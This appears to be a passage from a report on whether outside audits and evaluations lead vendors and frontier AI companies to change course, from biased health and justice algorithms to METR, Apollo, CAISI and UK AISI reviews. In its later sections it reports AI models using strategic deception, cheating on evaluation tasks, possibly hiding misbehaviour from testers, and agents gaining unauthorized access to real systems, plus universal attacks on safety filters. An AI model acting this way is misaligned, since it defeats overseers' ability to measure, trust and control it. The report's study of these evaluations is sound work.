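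Disputes that organizations settled in private were less likely to end in a repair or withdrawal. Several users of the video-calling service Zoom complained that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin. Zoom responded only after one tweet went viral, when it invited the man who posted it to a call. He came away convinced that Zoom was serious about fixing the problem, but the public never learned what the company had promised. This pattern seems to weaken the case for reporting flaws privately first, although coordinated disclosure has a publication date and Zoom's call did not. Causation may also run the other way, since an organization that has already decided to fix something has less reason to avoid discussing it in public.

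Most of the organizations that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Campaigners who went to court waited much longer, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to secure a settlement. Campaigners tend to sue organizations that have already refused to change, so the time and expense don't make courts a poor route.

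The 40 cases are not a random sample, so 24 out of 40 does not establish a 60% success rate. Johnson and colleagues needed well-documented cases, which excludes faults that a company fixed quietly and complaints that nobody noticed. They also relied on public sources, and few organizations explained why they had stopped. Some may have been responding to shareholders or costs.

Losing one customer may also change little for the vendor. PredPol sold crime-prediction software to dozens of US police departments, and the study counts the software as abandoned because some of them dropped it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling.

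### Audits with a specific target and demand

Birhane and colleagues compared academic audits with those from other fields and found that journalists' audits had the most impact. These audits led, among other things, to the end of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favored rich, urban patients. Campaign groups and some lawyers were also effective. Foxglove, a nonprofit law firm, helped end the use of the algorithm that set British school-leavers' exam grades in 2020.

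Birhane and colleagues think academics achieve less partly because they rarely make demands. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% mentioned some form of "bias" in their abstracts, but only 14% mentioned "accountability". Audits had more effect when the auditors named a target, set out their goals and said how the target should respond. These choices seemed to matter more than whether the auditor worked for the company or whether the audit came before or after release.

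This comparison probably makes journalists' audits look more effective than they are. Birhane and colleagues judged journalism by two of its most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, while their academic sample included hundreds of conference papers, many of them obscure. They also counted media coverage as a form of impact, which a news outlet gets simply by publishing. Their advice to be specific is still plausible, because it is harder for a vendor to answer a precise demand with a vague promise, but the vendor may also fix only the problem named in the demand.

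### A care-allocation tool that predicted costs

Two medical cases show what can happen after a specific finding. In one of them, the vendor helped to design the repair.

US hospitals run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so many hospitals use software to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The paper didn't name it, but the press soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group.

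"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" used data from a large hospital that ran the software, so the researchers did not need the vendor's cooperation. The data included the risk scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The researchers also knew what the algorithm was designed to predict, which outside auditors can rarely find out.

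This hospital automatically qualified patients with scores in the top 3% for the program and referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with scores at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until this gap disappeared would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

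The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year, without using race, and hospitals treated this as a measure of how much help the patient needed. But Black patients receive less care for the same illnesses, for reasons including poverty and distrust of doctors. They cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how sick they are.

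Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data to see how much the choice of what to predict mattered. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| What the algorithm predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
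| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that bought the software to control its spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the vendor after finishing their analysis but before publishing it. The vendor repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million insured patients, and found the same bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the vendor then tried an algorithm that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758. This is the source of the widely quoted 84% reduction in bias:

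(48,772 − 7,758) ÷ 48,772 = 84%

The figure comes from an experiment, not a product in use. In the paper, Obermeyer and colleagues described putting an improved version into a future release as a goal.

In public, the company was more defensive. On 25 October 2019, the day the paper was published, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". In a news story reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", saying that hospitals were meant to combine the score with other information, especially a doctor's expertise.

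The study had already tested how much doctors' judgment corrected the bias, and found that it corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had filled the same number of places by drawing patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

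It is unclear whether the repair ever reached hospitals. More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". According to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*, he said at the hearing that it was unclear whether this particular algorithm was still on the market. He also said many developers still sold cost predictions as measures of "health risks" or "health needs".

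The case, often described as a success, was a partial one. The vendor accepted the measurement and helped find a repair that worked on its own data. But no public re-audit of the product exists, and nobody outside the company seems to know what it did next. In his testimony, Obermeyer placed more trust in buyers. He wanted public health programs such as Medicare to pay only for algorithms whose developers state exactly what the algorithms predict, and to check those predictions on independent data, both overall and for protected groups.

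### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a vendor of medical-records software, sold several hundred US hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic rebuilt the model after independent investigations revealed flaws. According to Johnson and colleagues, the second version used completely different inputs and a different definition of what it was predicting. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data.

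Rebuilding the model goes much further than adjusting a threshold or patching the cases that investigators had found. Hospitals also had reason to want a better model, since false alarms waste nurses' time and missed cases can kill patients. But Johnson and colleagues report only that Epic rebuilt the model, not whether the new version finds sepsis more accurately. Local training makes the repair harder to audit. If every hospital has its own version, a good result at one is weak evidence about the others, and an outside researcher would have to repeat the test at many hospitals to judge the product overall.

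### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

Auditors had much less success with COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. In an audit published in 2016, ProPublica accused the score of racial discrimination. Northpointe, which made the score, denied this. Birhane and colleagues credit the audit with setting the precedent for later audits of algorithms. But Northpointe had a serious argument for leaving the score unchanged.

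Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that the two sides were using different definitions of fairness. ProPublica's is called equalized odds:

P(rated high risk | reoffends) is the same for every group, and so is P(rated high risk | does not reoffend)

Northpointe's is called calibration:

P(reoffends | rated high risk) is the same for every group, and so is P(reoffends | rated low risk)

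Here P(A | B) means the probability of A among people for whom B is true. A score can satisfy one definition and badly violate the other, even though they sound alike. The table shows an invented example with two groups of 1,000 people, in which 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Of these, reoffend | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
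| Rated low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Of these, reoffend | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 300 (60%) | 100 (14%) |

The score is calibrated, because a high rating means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group. But among people who would never have reoffended, those in group A are about four times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B.

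Better engineering cannot remove this conflict entirely. Other researchers have proved that a score can satisfy both definitions only if it makes no errors or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Northpointe could have made the error rates more equal, but only by giving up calibration, and critics could then have accused it of unfairness in the other sense. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, and more careful measurement in an audit cannot settle that.

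Both definitions also treat the records of reoffending as accurate. If the police are quicker to decide that members of one group have broken their parole, a score can satisfy either definition and still reproduce that bias.

Optum's defense resembled Northpointe's. Impact Pro was calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same medical costs. But hospitals used it to find patients who needed help, so Obermeyer and colleagues could show that it was biased for that purpose, and Optum confirmed their numbers. ProPublica and Northpointe did not agree on what a fair risk score should achieve.

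### Comparing the cases

The table compares seven cases on six conditions that might explain why a vendor repairs a fault. The entries are judgments, and some are debatable.

| Case | Specific, measurable flaw | Cheap repair | Rivals named | Re-test promised | Buyer or regulator able to act | Repair in vendor's interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Yes | Fairly | Yes | None known | Customers could switch | Yes | Far fewer errors on the audited task |
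| Google image search | Yes | For one search | No | None known | No | Slightly | Audited search improved, similar ones still skewed |
| Twitter's photo cropping | Yes | Yes | No | None known | No | Slightly | Mostly withdrawn |
| Meta's housing ads | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, a court | No | New delivery system after six years |
| Optum's care tool | Yes | Fairly | No | None known | Yes | Mixed | Repair worked in an experiment, release unconfirmed |
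| Epic's sepsis model | Yes | No | No | None known | Yes, hospitals | Yes | Rebuilt |
| COMPAS | Yes, but disputed | No | No | None known | Yes, public agencies | Unclear | Vendor disputed the audit |

The clearest pattern among the audits that led to repairs is that they found a specific flaw that both the auditor and the vendor could measure. Optum repeated the researchers' analysis, IBM ran its own copy of the face-analysis audit, and Twitter did a larger study of its cropping algorithm. A vendor that has reproduced a bad result can still argue about what it means, but can't easily deny the result. COMPAS also had a measurable flaw, but its vendor did not accept that the audit had measured the right thing.

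The vendor's commercial interest seems to matter more than the cost of the repair. Epic rebuilt its model from scratch, which must have been expensive, but a better sepsis model is easier to sell. Optum's repair only required using the same data to predict something else, but it made the software worse at finding expensive patients, and there is no sign that it reached hospitals. Meta's repair raised its advertisers' costs, and Meta built it only under a court settlement. These are only three cases, and Optum may have released a repair without announcing it.

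Of the audits that led to repairs, only the face-analysis audit named rival vendors, so naming rivals can't be essential. It may have made those vendors act faster, but they also had a fairly cheap repair that improved their products, so the table can't show how much the competition added. The table also can't separate the effect of a promised re-test from that of a court order, because only Meta faced either, and it faced both.

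COMPAS is the only clear failure in the table, and it differs from most of the other cases in at least two ways: the sides disagreed about fairness, and no repair could satisfy both. Either difference might have been enough to stop a repair. The effect of publicity is even harder to assess, because all seven cases attracted a lot of attention. To learn whether publicity matters, researchers would need to compare these cases with equally serious faults that received little attention.

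Adding a few more famous cases would do little to show which conditions matter, since six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. Comparisons within one company are more informative because they hold much else constant. Meta appears to have made weaker corrections to job and credit ads, which the court settlement did not cover, than to the ads it did cover, which suggests that legal force matters. Microsoft's gap between groups was much larger on age than on gender, which suggests, less clearly, that public testing matters.

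## What outside evaluators have changed at frontier AI companies

Gender Shades and the audits modeled on it tested products already on sale, usually without the vendor's help, and counted mistakes the products made every day. In most evaluations of frontier models, the company invites the evaluators, often before release, and they look for rare and severe harms that may never have happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

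Evaluators cannot measure an error rate for a harm that has not occurred, so they measure abilities that would make the harm possible or criticize the company's argument that it is unlikely. The company reads their findings first, as in coordinated disclosure, but usually faces no deadline. Re-audits are also less useful because companies replace models so quickly. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of a report Anthropic had written in February. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither document covered.

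An evaluation's influence can be judged by whether it changes what the company decides to do. The smallest change is to the wording of a safety document. A company can also run an extra test, strengthen a safeguard such as a filter for dangerous requests, delay a model, or cancel its release. These changes can be easier to trace than a falling error rate, because evaluators sometimes give the company a list of requested changes and later publish which ones it made.

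### OpenAI's tests of an open-weight model

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI can't recall such a model or add filters to other people's copies, so it had to look for dangers before release. To simulate an attacker, its engineers trained a version of the model to comply with unsafe requests and to be better at biology and hacking. They then tested whether this version reached "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's own safety rules.

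*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that few outsiders have the equipment to repeat these tests. OpenAI instead asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticize its method. They received a draft paper, details of the training data and an hour of questions with its authors. According to METR (2025), OpenAI wanted only recommendations that would improve the tests, relate to catastrophic risk and take no more than 14 business days to carry out. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model.

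METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendations | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures | Fixed a version that overstated performance and reran all the models |
| Train the attacker's version on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors |
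| Show how scores rise when the model gets more computing time | Published this for one evaluation |
| State how much computing power, expertise and data the attacker has | Defined these in its paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for "High" capability | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

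An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. A fault in ProtocolQA could therefore have changed a model's rating.

On the last recommendation, OpenAI first told METR that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Unless a company shares its thresholds, outsiders cannot check whether it changed them after seeing the results.

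METR considers eight of its 17 recommendations implemented and says OpenAI counted nine. The unpublished criteria for counting a recommendation as implemented probably explain the difference. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of its six suggestions for additional tests.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 22 recommendations from all the reviewers combined. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. By OpenAI's count, the other ten recommendations were less urgent, but METR alone had made 11 of that kind, so the two organizations must have sorted or grouped them differently.

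OpenAI gave reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap.
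- The third was to measure how much an attacker would gain by using the open model wherever a closed one refused to answer. OpenAI said closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

These answers are reasonable, though the second was also convenient for OpenAI, because dropping ProtocolQA, the test that o3 had not beaten, might have made a High rating more likely. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have, because the criteria are secret.

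The review changed the tests. OpenAI built a new one from 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. The attacker's version of gpt-oss-120b scored below the expert threshold on it, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach High capability and released it. The extra work could in principle have led to a different decision, but at least one correction made the model look safer, because scores on the old version of ProtocolQA had overstated what models could do.

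The link between request and response is unusually clear here because METR and OpenAI both published lists. A public comparison of the draft and final papers would have made it even clearer, but OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to the differences because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe. One section considered an AI that could do researchers' jobs and so speed up dangerous research, including AI research. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to settle this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

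The survey asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven chose the lowest option, "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

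METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote one review of Anthropic's risk report as it stood and another that took into account the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. The second is *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

| | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who gave no direct answer | Anthropic counted this as a "no" (significant issue) | Resolved, if Anthropic discloses the missing answer |
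| Improvements to the software | Anthropic left out the word "modest" (minor issue) | Resolved, if Anthropic adds the word |
| Significant issues in total | 5 | 4 |
| Minor issues in total | 4 | 3 |
| Does the evidence establish that the risk is very low? | No | No |
| Does METR agree that the risk is very low? | Yes | Yes |

The expected revisions would correct one count and add one word, but METR's main objections would remain. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely" and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR also objected that the survey's title and wording encouraged low answers, and that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. The argument also had a gap, since an AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose the direction of that research.

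METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and because there were no credible reports of the model doing so in months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. An outside reviewer can therefore agree with a company's conclusion while finding that the company has not shown it to be true, and someone who reads only the review's conclusion would miss this.

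An earlier review had led to larger revisions. On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic had revised the report by 3 March. METR (2026) then withdrew two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not said clearly, in a way others could test, what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

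METR doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal every kind of misbehavior, partly because the model might recognize that it was being tested. It also advised Anthropic to find a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous abilities than a survey of 16 employees. Still, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible.

By the autumn, METR and Anthropic disagreed about substance as well as wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This matters more than a miscounted survey answer, because companies set such thresholds to decide when they need to do more. METR had much better access for this review,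 but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. That makes it hard for anyone else to judge who is right.

### Advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to evaluate an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. It advised Anthropic not to deploy the version, even inside the company, which was the most drastic advice given by any evaluator discussed here.

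Anthropic published the advice in its system card, the document that describes a model and its tests. It later released a different version of the model after further training. Companies train many early versions that they never intend to sell, so this does not necessarily mean that Anthropic cancelled a release.

Anthropic might have made the repair even without Apollo. According to Anthropic, its staff had already seen much the same behavior and traced most of it to a tendency to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. While investigating, they found that they had accidentally left out training examples meant to deal with such instructions. Restoring the examples wasn't enough, and they had to make several other changes to the training.

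Apollo's tests were also somewhat artificial. In most of them, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some used toy company names. Anthropic mentioned these limits but still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning. Apollo did not think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

The obvious next step would have been a re-test, but Anthropic had no results for the final model on Apollo's tests when it published the system card. Anthropic said, based on its own tests of similar situations, that the final model behaved about as well as its other released models. That may be right, but the public has only Anthropic's word that it fixed the problem. The outside testing may have made Anthropic's staff more confident in what they had seen, or made the problem harder to ignore, but the system card does not attribute any particular change to Apollo's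 tests.

### Government testers and repeated repairs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have a better record of changing safeguards. Both are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with the companies.

In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Attackers who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using, and CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

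UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 to test the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tested them again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters.

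Unlike Apollo's, this process included a re-test. OpenAI writes that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Universal attacks, which defeat a safeguard on almost any request, had become harder to find, and anyone developing one would probably have set off enough warnings to lose their account. UK AISI did not claim that such attacks had become impossible.

Anthropic had its own filters tested in the same way. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company patched some flaws individually, but responded to one universal attack by redesigning how its safeguards fit together, to cover the whole class of weakness. On the scale used for ordinary products, that redesign is an attempt at a general fix.

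The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to describe. NIST (2025) and UK AISI referred readers to the companies' posts for details, so they at least did not dispute the accounts. No full list of the flaws the testers reported has been made public.

The results support the case for reporting flaws privately. Neither government body threatened to embarrass the companies, but both companies still made repairs, some very quickly. They had good reasons to cooperate, since a hijacked agent would harm paying customers and a filter can be improved without retraining the main model. The testers also had more access than any outside attacker. They saw internal documents and early versions of the safeguards, and could test models with some protections removed.

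UK AISI's pre-release testing depends on the company's goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI could still find flaws after release, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before anyone used the model.

### When the model cheats on the test

A company can act on a specific flaw that evaluators find, but it's less clear what it should do when they cannot get a reliable answer, as happened when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

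METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the instructions prohibited. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

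| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

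METR's summary does not describe any change OpenAI made because of the finding. The failed measurement gave OpenAI little to fix, and METR's overall conclusion was reassuring, so OpenAI had no reason to delay. OpenAI could have tried to make the model cheat less, but even a good result on a re-test would have been ambiguous, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehavior was so easy to see, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less.

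The earlier audits did not have this problem. When Microsoft's face-analysis product made fewer mistakes on new photographs, nobody had to wonder whether it was hiding them. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell real improvement from concealment. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was not getting easier either.

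### Did reports or events lead to the 2026 pauses?

Companies also learn about dangers when something goes wrong, and this can change a risk assessment more than an outside review does. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was expected to lead to a corrected count and an added word. Anthropic later disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The February report had not considered those platforms. Anthropic then changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

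The comparison is a little unfair to METR, which had reviewed the section on automated research but not those on biological and chemical weapons. However, reviewers who work from a company's own account of its risks will generally struggle to find risks it has overlooked.

More serious incidents followed in July 2026. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Others happened while outsiders were testing OpenAI's models. OpenAI says UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The next day Irregular, a company that runs security tests, reported that a badly configured test had let OpenAI's models reach the internet. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and later described changes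 it had made over the following month.

OpenAI paused some of its work twice after the break-in. Axios reported in August 2026 that on 18 August the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and that it would rewrite its safety rules. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said this pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

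The timing suggests that events led to both pauses. The second began after an incident, and the first came within weeks of the break-in. METR investigated the break-in and published its findings in August, so its work could have influenced the first pause or the new rules. Its president also gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident, but METR dates this to 30 September, the day before the second pause ended.

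The distinction between a report and an event is not entirely clear here. The break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI learned of the problem at Irregular from the evaluator. METR's investigation could also have helped OpenAI decide what to change before resuming, even if it played no part in the decision to stop.

Incidents probably influence companies more than evaluations do because they are harder to dismiss. Anthropic could point out that Apollo's tests used made-up companies, but the Hugging Face break-in involved a real company's computers. The victim of a break-in can also complain publicly or sue, whereas a danger that an evaluator finds before release has not yet harmed anyone.

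### How strong were the responses?

The table sorts the cases by the strongest response that followed. The last column is a judgment of how much the evaluators influenced that response.

| Case | Strongest response | Did the evaluators cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | None described | – |
| METR on Anthropic's automated-research section | Wording, expected | Yes |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report | Wording, including parts of the argument | Yes |
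| METR and others on gpt-oss | Extra tests | Yes, mostly |
| CAISI and UK AISI on OpenAI and Anthropic | Safeguards | Yes, by the companies' accounts |
| Apollo on an early Claude Opus 4 | More training before release | Unclear, as Anthropic had seen the problem |
| OpenAI's 2026 pauses | Delay | Mainly events |

No evaluator's report clearly delayed or canceled a release in these cases. The reviewers of gpt-oss were not asked about the release, and METR agreed in each of its reviews of Anthropic's reports that the risk was low. Only Apollo advised against deployment, and it was judging a version that Anthropic was still changing. These cases therefore provide little evidence of what a company would do if evaluators told it, a week before launch, that the finished model was too dangerous to release.

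Some of the evaluators' influence may also be missing from the public record. A company that holds a model back for a few days while it fixes a reported flaw does not have to announce the delay. Companies may also test more carefully when they know METR or UK AISI will look at the results.

Comparing the size of the responses can also make evaluations look less useful than they are. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in one business day. If criminals had found them first, OpenAI might have had to take the product offline for weeks, and the table would show a larger response to the attack than to the evaluation.

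## Access, publication rights and legal duties in frontier evaluation

The audits that led to repairs had usually found a fault the vendor could measure itself, and the vendor had either a commercial reason or a court order to fix it. Evaluators of frontier models mostly work under private contracts. These contracts set what evaluators can examine and how much of their findings becomes public, so they largely determine whether anyone outside the company could press for a repair.

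The contracts changed substantially during 2026. In September, after details of the Hugging Face break-in came out, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with staff-like access. Anthropic announced its first team in October, and OpenAI named four organizations in November.

### Who chooses and pays

Companies still pick their own evaluators, and experts worry about the effect on independence, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI can also screen the staff of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but it also lets a company quietly exclude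 a critic.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rules out paying for favorable results, but assessors may still want the same client to hire them again, the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

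The independence of Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, is harder to judge. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money counts in Goodfire's favor, but it would still be uncomfortable for Goodfire to criticize a client that might make another offer.

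Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence partly as holding no equity in the company under evaluation. The definition also excludes evaluators who depend on that company for money, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic says it would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists. It aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

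Anthropic is also discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would cover their own costs. That would remove the financial conflict, but evaluators would still need the company's permission to conduct further evaluations.

### What the evaluator may see

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger then depends partly on how well the company monitors its own systems, which evaluators cannot determine by questioning the model.

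Private evidence can matter a great deal in an external review. In October 2026 METR published its assessment of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report, which included examples of past worrying behavior and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, METR concluded from these examples that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that two ways for a model to sabotage safety research were riskier. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards.

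The biosecurity group SecureBio had similar access when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on chemical and biological weapons. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material. Over two months, Anthropic also answered more than 70 SecureBio questions that an outsider with an ordinary account could not have asked.

The table compares four sets of terms, starting with those for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated on its tasks. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a pilot that puts six Apollo people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

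| Evaluator | What it sees | What the company can do to the report | What the evaluator can tell readers about this |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | The finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | Review and approve it before publication | METR disclosed the approval and its legal basis |
| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Remove information in set categories, but not veto the report | What access and information it really had |
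| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Request removal of confidential information, but not of a finding just because it is unfavorable | How removals affected its conclusions |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests | Request removal of non-public information, and block results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

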